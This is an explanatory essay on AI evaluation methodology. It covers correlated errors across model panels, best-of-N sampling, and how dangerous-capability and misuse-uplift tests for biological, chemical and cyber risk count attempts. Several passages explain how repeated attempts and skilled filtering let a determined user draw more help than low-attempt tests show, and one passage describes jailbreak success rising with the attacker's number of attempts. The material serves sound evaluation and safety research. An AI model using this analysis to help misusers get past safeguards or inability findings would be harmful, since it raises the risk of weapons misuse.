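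Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes. Five smaller open-weight models, each used with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were worth 3.5 independent votes.

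Models' errors can be even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The average of the three models' forecasts is therefore worth about as much as the average of 1.2 independent forecasts. The formula suits forecasting well because nobody can tell which forecast is right until the event has happened.

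A panel with a high n_eff isn't necessarily good. A tenth judge that answered at random would add no information to Kohli's panel, but because its errors would be uncorrelated with the others', the average correlation would drop to 0.31 and n_eff would rise from 2.18 to 2.62. Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. When they combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, the panel had an n_eff of 3.8 and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier models had an n_eff of only 1.4 but reached 93.3%.

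### A skilled user needs only one right answer

The effective number of votes measures how much correlation reduces the benefit of voting or averaging. A skilled user who filters the answers needs only one of them to be right, so the same correlation can hurt that user much less.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when a hidden common factor links the models' errors, a majority vote has a minimum error rate that no number of models can reduce. If each model is right with probability a, and ρ is the strength of the link, the minimum is

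Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the vote is wrong at least 20% of the time, even with a million models. Under the same assumptions, however, the chance that every model is wrong falls to zero as the number of models grows, because each model keeps some chance of success on every task. Real models may have no chance at all on some tasks, and n_eff can't show whether that is so. The invented models Half and Faint had the same correlation, 0.44, so no number of samples from either would be worth more than 2.3 votes. Yet with 500 samples per task, Faint solved about five times as many tasks as Half.

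In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. A user who could always recognize the right answer would have found it among the nine answers on 94.9% of items, while the vote was right on only 72.0%. Correlated errors still limited that user, because if the errors had been independent, all nine models would have been wrong on less than one item.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each and found a similar gap.

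| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |

The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model but less accurate than the best one. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

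Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15), so the 98.4% doesn't show that the models collectively knew almost all the answers. Kohli's result has the same problem, because nine random guesses among three options would include the right answer 97.4% of the time. The models didn't guess at random, and many of their right answers surely reflect knowledge, but the share of questions that at least one model got right can't separate knowledge from luck.

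Counting how many models answered each question correctly gives a rough idea of how much luck could matter. Every model failed five of the legal questions, and only one to three models solved each of another 22. If all the correct answers to those 22 were luck, the share of questions the models could answer falls to 91.1%, barely above the best single model's score. This probably underestimates the share, since a strong model may know something the others don't.

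Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of filtering because the options already include the right answer. A lawyer who could recognize it among the 15 models' answers could recognize it just as well among the four options. On Manrique and colleagues' free-text questions, where a model had to produce the answer itself, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

### Count the tasks that no model solves

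To estimate how much a user gains from access to several models, an evaluator should measure the share of tasks that no model solves and compare it with the share that one model fails to solve given the same total number of samples. The totals should match because extra attempts would solve more tasks even without a second model.

Suppose model A has a success probability of 0.3 on sixty tasks, 0.02 on another twenty and 0 on the last twenty. Model B also solves the first sixty easily. It can't solve the twenty tasks where A's success probability is 0.02, but it has a success probability of 0.05 on ten of the tasks that A can't solve.

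| Samples per task | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 from A | 77 |
| 50 from A and 50 from B | 82 |
| 200 from A | 80 |
| 100 from A and 100 from B | 87 |

If the evaluator first draws 100 samples from A and then adds 100 from B, the score rises by ten tasks. Drawing more samples from A instead would have gained three of those ten. With only 100 samples in total, including B adds five tasks. At that fixed total, B would lower the score if it couldn't solve any task that A can't, because every sample from B would replace one from A that might have solved a difficult task.

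As with splitting samples among several prompts, splitting them among several models is safer on average than picking one at random, but it can do worse than using only the best one.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how many human answers to open-ended tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a rope, had a close match among models' answers. Each model added to the pool contributed fewer new matches than the one before, which fits the similarity across models that Jiang and colleagues reported for open-ended requests. Even the whole pool matched fewer of the human answers than a smaller set of new human answers did. Each added model also increased the total number of answers, so this result doesn't show how a mix of models compares with the same number of answers from one model.

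The best evidence on tasks with right answers comes from FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems. The model solved 29% in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and the last added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then added 95 runs by other models and systems. Together, the 127 runs solved 57% of the problems.

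GPT-5 was not run 127 times, but if its gains had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have reached about 47%. By that estimate, the other models and systems added around ten points more than extra runs of GPT-5 would have. About half of that came from ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model or system did. It was the only system with a web search tool, and Epoch AI thinks this explains its advantage. Web search may have helped as much as all the differences between models did. An evaluator should therefore give each model the tools that a user would have. Otherwise, the comparison may attribute gains to a model that came from its search tool.

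Of the 165 problems that any run solved, 140 were solved by at least two of Epoch AI's six groups of runs, and GPT-5 solved only one that no other group did. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of the problems that no run had solved, and every attempt failed.

These scores are now out of date, and newer models can shrink the set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers a harder set of 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 that earlier models had solved, and four that none of them had. An evaluator should date any count of tasks that no model solves, and repeat the count when a user could get access to a new model.

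Testing many models with only a few samples each can miss a model that would solve the task. Suppose ten models fail a task five times each. Those fifty failures put the 95% upper bound on the models' average success rate at about 6%, but one model could still succeed 45% of the time if the others never do. A user who used all fifty attempts on that model would almost certainly succeed. The evaluator should draw as many samples from each model as a user might, then use the same data to calculate results for smaller, equal numbers of total samples.

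Evaluators should also read the tasks that every model fails. Manrique and colleagues found an explanation for each of the five legal questions that no model answered correctly. One depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed point of law. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more specific answer instead. Counting all five as beyond the models' ability would make the models look weaker than they are.

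## How evaluations of dangerous capabilities count attempts

Developers and government institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities often make ten or fewer attempts at each task, far fewer than a determined user could make.

### An expert who chooses at every step

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test called expert best-of-N, which closely resembles what such a user does. At each step of an agent's task, the model writes N possible next actions instead of one. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert takes the first one that looks likely to make progress. The agent carries it out and the process repeats.

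Choosing among options at every step works far better than choosing among finished attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step ruins the attempt. A single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and sixteen complete attempts include a success 1.6% of the time. An expert who can recognize a right step and sees sixteen options at each step will complete the task more than 99.9% of the time, although the model writes 160 steps in both cases.

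Phuong and colleagues wanted to know how often the model would succeed without the expert, so they converted the expert's choices into a probability. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain the conversion. Taking option number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first option and 2.6 bits for the second. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have made the choice alone. If the expert takes options i₁ to i_k over k steps, then

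estimated success rate = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × … × 1/(i_k(i_k + 1))

The possible values for one step (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on without end) add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

The Google DeepMind team also used a milestone method, which divides a task into stages. They started the agent at each stage with the earlier stages already completed, and multiplied the chances of passing each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reexamines a four-stage task on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten runs at every stage. Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task in one run below one in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have supported a limit of only about one in 11, so nearly all of the apparent certainty comes from the multiplication. At a chance of one in 2,700 per run, a user who made 1,000 runs would still have a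 31% chance of at least one success.

### What the estimates missed

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten harmless computing and logic tasks, using GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o. They measured the true success rate with 100 complete runs per task. They used three runs with sixteen options at each step for expert best-of-N, and 100 samples per stage for the milestone method. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

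| Task | Measured success | Expert best-of-N estimate | Milestone estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it and edit it again | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Write three scripts that build on each other | 76% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 0.4% | 39.2% |
| Calculate gas volumes | 91% | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 0.4% | 95.2% |

The expert best-of-N estimates were too low on all ten tasks, by factors from about 4 to more than 500, even though Højmark and colleagues left out the expert's failed runs. Including those runs would have lowered the averages further. The order of the estimates was also wrong. The estimate was higher for the program-editing task, which the model almost always failed, than for the gas calculation, which it usually solved.

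The formula's main fault is that it never gives a step a success probability above one half. If nearly every option at a step is good, the model needs no help, but the formula still halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight stages, and (1/2)^8 is 0.4%, the same as the estimate in the table. No other conversion from bits to probability would fix this, because adding enough trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, can give it as many total bits as a hard task, while the true success rates stay far apart.

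The milestone estimates were closer, but the measured rate fell outside their 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks. The method assumes that an agent must complete every stage in the prescribed order, but agents often reached the right answer another way. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that followed the order, the measured rate fell outside the interval for just one task.

Both errors make a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous when a safety argument relies on the model's inability. For assessing misuse, though, the conversion was unnecessary. A misuser with the expert's skill could give the model the same help, so the share of tasks the expert completed and the number of options they had to read would have been more informative than an estimate of what the model could do alone.

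### What evaluators do now

These methods have mostly fallen out of use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods in current misuse evaluations: automated tests, expert red-teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help) and uplift trials with human participants. Red-teaming still uses a skilled person, who now usually rates the result instead of supplying choices for a formula. Milestones are still used to measure how far a model gets.

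Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, covers two levels of chemical and biological risk. CB-1 means giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 means replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tasks in modeling biological sequences, with eight attempts at each task under every set of conditions. It did not explain why it chose eight.

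On the first of these tasks, Anthropic compared the model's average prediction score with the scores of 57 skilled people. The average was above the 90th percentile of the human scores, and one of the model's eight attempts beat the best person. The average is what a user would expect from running the model once, but a user who made all eight attempts and could tell which was best would have had a better result than any of the 57 people.

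Anthropic also gave the model eight scored reports of an older model's attempts and asked it to improve on them. The scores rose on every measure, though the model also had twice as many tokens and twelve times as long to use its tools. Independent attempts can't capture this kind of gain because each one starts without seeing earlier attempts.

The CB-1 results are harder to interpret. On one automated test, Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one of ten items, and did so once. The text of the card doesn't give the number of trials, and one success in five attempts would imply a very different p from one in a hundred. Anthropic also warns that the scorer may reject some valid answers and accept some that wouldn't work, and plans to retire the test.

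Several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version trained without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. However, Anthropic states elsewhere in the card that it ran all these evaluations on the final snapshot. The choice of snapshot matters for filtering because differences in post-training can affect output diversity as well as refusal rates.

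Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 partly because the model "tended to converge on the same design regardless of how it was prompted". If true, more samples would mostly have repeated one idea. This is better evidence of inability than a low average score, because it also applies to a user who generates many designs and keeps the best. But it rests on the impressions of red-teamers, with no count of how many designs they generated or how many were different. They also used the helpful-only snapshot, in which Anthropic suspects such weaknesses are more pronounced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also cites weaknesses carried over from Mythos 5.1 as a reason for ruling out CB-2. Generating fifty designs from several prompts and grouping them by main idea would test the claim more rigorously.

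### Attempts in cyber tests

To evaluate cyber capabilities, Anthropic used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser component. The model made five attempts at each flaw in each of two settings. In one it worked without interruption, and in the other the software urged it to continue whenever it stopped early. Anthropic reports the average progress per attempt and the total number of complete successes out of 410 attempts. Neither figure shows whether the successes were spread across many flaws or concentrated on a few.

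SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four.

Two scores per model are enough to show that the models fail differently. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. In fact, three more attempts solved only about 29% of the tasks it missed on the first, so most of its failures recurred. For Astra the figure was about 93%, so most of its first-attempt failures were bad luck. A single attempt per task would have given a fair idea of what a user could get from Sol in four attempts, but would have underestimated Astra.

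OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same logic to safeguards. It reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals, as a function of the attacker's number of attempts. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so its failure rate is the attacker's pass@k with k = n. A similar curve for capability would show what an attacker could gain from more attempts.

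*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, focuses on longer attempts rather than more attempts. Its data include five runs on each of 71 cyber puzzles and on a simulated network attack with 32 milestones. A run could use up to 50 million tokens on a puzzle and 100 million on the simulation. The software notified the model when it had succeeded, so the model could keep trying within the same run. The paper plots average score against tokens used.

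Larger budgets substantially improved the cyber results, and fixed budgets increasingly understated what newer models could do. Across five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, splitting the compute among separate runs helped least when the model worked in a persistent environment, such as a computer terminal. On such tasks, five long runs could reveal more about what a model can do than fifty short ones.

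| Evaluation | Attempts | Main result reported | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's milestone tests, 2024 | 10 per stage | Upper limit on the chance that one full run succeeds | Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra |
| Anthropic, CB-1 automated tests | Not given in the text | Average scores, plus items fully solved on one test | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores |
| Anthropic, CB-2 automated tests | 8 per condition | Average, with individual runs plotted | Final Mythos 5.1 |
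| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 5 per flaw in each of two settings | Average progress and total successes | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off |
| SRE-Bench, as reported by noze | Up to 4 counted | pass@1 and pass@4 | GPT-6 Astra |
| McFadyen and colleagues, cyber tests | 5 long runs per task | Average score against tokens used | Ten models on the puzzles, five on the simulation |

None of these tests scores the model's most common answer, but their numbers of attempts can't be compared directly. One run on a UK cyber puzzle could use fifty times as many tokens as one of Anthropic's ordinary attempts at its first CB-2 task, and that run could include many rejected answers.

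A model's name may not identify its version either. The UK institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Versions also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1.

### What an inability argument requires

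For some models, the number of attempts no longer affects whether a developer can claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. At launch it reported that the model had reached that level. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is incapable of cyberattacks at that level, so it relies on safeguards. The number of attempts still matters for the inability claims that developers continue to make, such as Anthropic's about CB-2, and for weaker models whose weights they plan to publish.

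In the 2024 template for a cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues, the effort required of evaluators depends on the attacker. If the attacker is sophisticated, evaluators should improve the prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model, testing each change on a separate set of tasks. They should continue until the remaining failures are genuine and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably give a large improvement.

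The template does not specify a number of attempts, but repeated sampling is known to often give large improvements. A score from a few attempts can therefore meet the strictest standard only if the evaluator also shows that more attempts would add little. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt is 45%. After eight failures, the bound is 31%. Neither bound is low enough to rule out success by a user who can make fifty attempts, and extrapolating from so few samples would not settle the question.

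Goemans and colleagues accept less effort when the attackers are less sophisticated. This makes sense for fine-tuning, which takes skill, but less so for repeated attempts, since anyone can run a prompt again. Their proposed tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. Even a novice can filter these attempts perfectly, because the string is either found or not. In a real attack, the novice may get less feedback, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the evaluator should take the realistic number of attempts from the risk model.

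The template compares the model's score with that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Suppose apprentices solve 30% of the puzzles and the model averages 20% over five attempts. The model's average is below the threshold, but if it has a 20% chance of solving any given puzzle on each attempt, a user who tries every puzzle five times will solve about 67% of them. The score and the threshold need to be based on the same amount of effort.

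Because of possible crossovers, evaluators who fine-tune the model should also compare its versions at the number of attempts they expect from the attacker.

### The missing counts

The most useful missing figures are the success counts for each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show how precisely the evaluator knows the model's true probability of success. A rate of 40% could come from two successes in five attempts or 400 in 1,000. Success counts would also distinguish a model like Split from one like Even. In these invented results, both models attempt each of seventy tasks five times and succeed on average about 20% of the time.

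| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, first model | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Tasks, second model | 23 | 29 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first model solved 14 tasks on every attempt and never solved the others. The second solved 47 tasks at least once, 29 of them only once, so it would probably solve many of the 23 it never solved if given more attempts.

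Anthropic's plots of individual runs partly meet this need for its CB-2 tasks, although the plots for the first task omit runs below the human median. The curves of McFadyen and colleagues show how the average grows with the budget, but not which tasks account for the growth.

Evaluators would also need to report how many different wrong answers the model gave. Some already collect part of this information. In their tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues used a judge model to end a run after three consecutive submissions with the same meaning. Reporting how often runs ended this way on each task, and whether separate runs ended on the same answer, would help identify shared failures.

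Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the tasks and transcripts of a dangerous-capability test, but not the counts, because a table like the one above doesn't identify any task or describe any method. Goemans and colleagues recommend independent review of the transcripts of individual runs. A reviewer with that access could count the successes and group the failures without publishing the tasks or answers.

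## Turn the measurements into an estimate of misuse uplift

Success counts describe a model, but misuse uplift depends on what a particular person can do with it. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the chance that this person completes the whole task with the model, and the chance that they complete it without. The procedure is:

1. Split the task into steps that must all succeed.
2. At each step, estimate p, the chance that one sample solves it, and give a range for the estimate.
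3. Set k, the number of samples the user can afford to check at that step.
4. Estimate u, the chance that the user completes the step without the model. This includes anything they can look up and any retries they have time for.
5. Combine u, p and k at each step, then multiply across the steps.

Suppose the user turns to the model only when their own effort fails. If the two fail independently, both fail with probability (1 − u)(1 − p)^k, so the step succeeds with probability

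1 − (1 − u)(1 − p)^k

The product of these probabilities is the chance of completing every step with the model, and the product of the values of u is the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies the chances of success when every step is necessary, and it multiplies the chances of failure when any one of several routes is enough.

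### A task with five steps

Suppose a task has five steps and a user succeeds at each half the time. Working alone, the user finishes the task 0.5^5 of the time, or about 3%.

The user now also has a model with p = 0.3 at every step, can check ten samples per step, and always recognizes a right answer. All ten samples fail 0.7^10 of the time, or 2.8%, so the user and the model both fail at a step 1.4% of the time, and the user finishes the task 93% of the time. If the model always fails at one step, the user has only their own 50% chance there, and their chance of finishing the task drops to 47%.

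Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Here that ratio is about 30, or 15 if the model always fails at one step. If the user could never finish alone, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. A rise from 0.01% to 0.3% is also thirtyfold, so an evaluator should report both probabilities along with the ratio.

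A run of failures at a step doesn't prove that p = 0 there, so the estimate for the whole task is a range. In the table, the low figure is calculated with p = 0 at the failed step, and the high figure with the 95% upper bound on p.

| Failures at the step, with no successes | Chance that the user finishes the task |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47% to 92% |
| 50 | 47% to 69% |
| 200 | 47% to 54% |

After ten failures, the evaluator can hardly distinguish a model that leaves a serious gap from one that leaves almost none.

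The other steps are uncertain too. If the estimate of 0.3 comes from three successes in ten attempts at each step, the true p could be much lower or higher. If the evaluator treats every value of p as equally likely before the test and averages over the values that fit the results, the chance of finishing falls from 93% to 87%, because a low p reduces it more than a high p can raise it.

### Failures that the user and the model share

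The formula assumes that the user and the model fail independently. Their failures may be correlated, because a step that confuses people may also be poorly explained in published sources, and the model learned from those sources.

Suppose each step has a 20% chance of containing a trap that neither the user nor the model can get past. On steps without a trap, let the user succeed 62.5% of the time and let the model have p = 0.375, so that the user still completes half of all steps alone and the model still solves 30% on the first attempt. The chance of finishing the task together then drops from 93% to 32%. In the extreme case, where the model solves only the steps the user could have done anyway, the chance of finishing stays at 3%.

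The evaluator can look for shared blind spots by giving people and the model the same versions of each step and counting how often both fail on the same one.

Success can also be correlated across steps. Suppose half of all users manage each step 90% of the time and the other half manage it 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, but a randomly chosen user finishes without the model 30% of the time, because the skilled ones tend to succeed at every step. With the model, the average user still finishes 93% of the time. The uplift is therefore about threefold rather than thirtyfold, although the average results at each step haven't changed. Murray and colleagues propose handling such cases with a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. It is simpler to run the calculation separately for each type of user.

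### The user's baseline and checking budget

The evaluator should describe the user before testing the model, since otherwise it is easy to choose a user who makes the result look better or worse. Zhang proposes describing six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Prior knowledge affects both u and how well the user can judge an answer. Money and time limit how many answers the user can generate and check.

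The checking budget, k, follows from the time available. A user who has 100 hours and needs two hours per check can check fifty answers. At a physical step, checking an answer may mean carrying out an experiment, so the user might manage only two or three.

Assuming a fixed number of checks per step can underestimate the user's chance of finishing. Suppose four steps have p = 0.3, the last step has p = 0.03, and the user can make fifty checks in total. With ten checks per step, the user finishes 60% of the time. But a user who moves on as soon as they solve a step usually reaches the last one with more than forty checks left, and finishes 86% of the time.

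The baseline is hard to guess, even for experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks. Forecasters and subject experts predicted that 12% of the people with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, but 6.6% did. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counts a measured baseline among the trial's main benefits, because people had disagreed strongly about what novices could do.

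Participants in the trial who had model access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or more than 800 over the eight weeks. Many of these were follow-up questions rather than new attempts, but the ten or fewer attempts per task in many current evaluations is clearly a small number for such a user.

### Which shortcuts raise the estimate and which lower it

Evaluators often have to take shortcuts. The table shows how six such shortcuts could change the estimate for the five-step task. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

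| Shortcut | Actual situation | Estimate with the shortcut | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | The model fails ten times at one step, but its p there may not be 0 | 47% | up to 92% |
| One prompt | At one step p is 0 with the tested prompt and 0.3 with another, and the user tries each five times | 47% | 87% |
| Only the RL-trained model | At one step p is 0 for the trained model and 0.02 for the base model, and the user checks 100 of the base model's samples | 47% | 88% |
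| Perfect filter | The user also accepts 20% of wrong answers | 93% | 42% |
| Free checking | The user has time for only two samples per step | 93% | 25% |
| Independent attempts | The model always solves 30% of the versions of each step and never solves the rest | 93% | 12% |

The first three shortcuts understate uplift and the last three overstate it. The sizes of these errors depend on the invented numbers, so an evaluator can't assume that they will cancel.

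The choice of model version matters most when developers publish the weights. A user of a hosted model gets the version the developer offers. Zhang points out that once the weights are public, users can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. If the base weights are public too, a user who can check hundreds of answers may do better with the base model on some steps because of the crossover. The evaluator should therefore test every version the user could obtain and use the best result at each step.

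The 42% in the table applies to a user who tries each step themselves first, knows whether they have succeeded, and if not, checks up to ten of the model's samples and takes the first one they accept. For a user who skips their own attempt and accepts the model's first answer at every step, the model lowers the chance of finishing from 3% to 0.2%.

People do sometimes rely on a model in this way. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. A user who filters answers has to be willing to reject all of them, but these participants had mostly stopped admitting that they didn't know.

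### When a repeated answer matters

Low output diversity is no evidence of safety if the model's typical answer is right. Suppose a model gives the same right answer in 95% of its samples at every step. Its output is very repetitive, but a user who takes one sample per step still finishes the task 88% of the time. Low diversity protects against misuse only when the typical answer is wrong and the right one is rare or absent. Anthropic's observation that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design therefore supports its claim that the model lacks the ability only if that design is inadequate.

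Even a wrong answer that the model always repeats may not matter much. Suppose again that the model fails at one of the five steps and has p = 0.3 at the rest. The effect depends on the user's own chance at the failed step:

| User's chance at the failed step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 100% (the user knows how, or can look it up) | 94% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 5% | 5% |

The model is equally incapable in all three cases. A list of tasks that a model fails is therefore weak evidence for an inability argument until the evaluator knows which of those tasks the user could do alone or with a different model. Failures limit misuse only at steps where the user has no good alternative.

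### What uplift trials have found

An uplift trial measures the result directly by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks modeled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

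Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

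The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also say that researchers who want to claim safety should test whether the effect lies within acceptable limits, since a non-significant difference doesn't show that it does.

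Progress within the tasks was more informative than the final results. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. Likewise, in the five-step calculation, a model can help with most steps but make little difference to how many people finish if one difficult step remains.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked for such a step in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set on a computer and then assemble them by hand. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 requested the right pieces, and 12 completed the task. The manual work therefore seemed to be the main obstacle.

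But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some were right. In their last recorded attempt, 23 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen a workable combination and succeeded at the same rate in the laboratory, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work.

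This is close to a real case of imperfect filtering. For 93% of the 60 people, the pieces requested included the right ones, but only 55% used them. A calculation that assumed a perfect filter would have missed most of the losses at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice, including some mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift.

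Trials on written and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

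The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio divides the joint result by the better of the person's and the model's separate results, and in these cases it was below 1. The novices had several models and plenty of time, so a calculation based on sampling would have predicted that they would at least match a single model. They must have ignored or changed correct answers, or asked the models worse questions than those in the test.

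The two trials are consistent, because a novice can submit a right answer to a written problem without understanding it, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a smaller trial, identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure. For the physical steps, an evaluator should therefore treat p as the chance that the advice is right and multiply it by the chance that the user can carry it out.

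### A threshold for material uplift

After a trial measures the difference between groups, someone still has to decide how large a difference is too large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for making that decision before the results are known. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and specifies who may take part, which threats the study covers and what counts as "material" uplift.

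The chemical, biological and radiological studies admitted only people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a relevant degree. Other researchers can reuse this definition of the baseline user. Participants wrote plans for invented scenarios, and experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved a model.

One group used the model from the start, a second used only the internet, and a third wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design measures whether the model helps people create a plan and whether it helps them improve one. Uplift counts as material if at least one rating improves by at least 10% of its scale in both comparisons, and both improvements are statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested.

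Gupta and colleagues applied the rules to an unreleased model, using 527 red teams. They found material uplift only in the radiological domain. But in each of the four domains, experts judged that at least 19% of the model-assisted plans they reviewed showed expert-level instruction. A test of the model's answers alone would therefore have flagged all four domains. The developers then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

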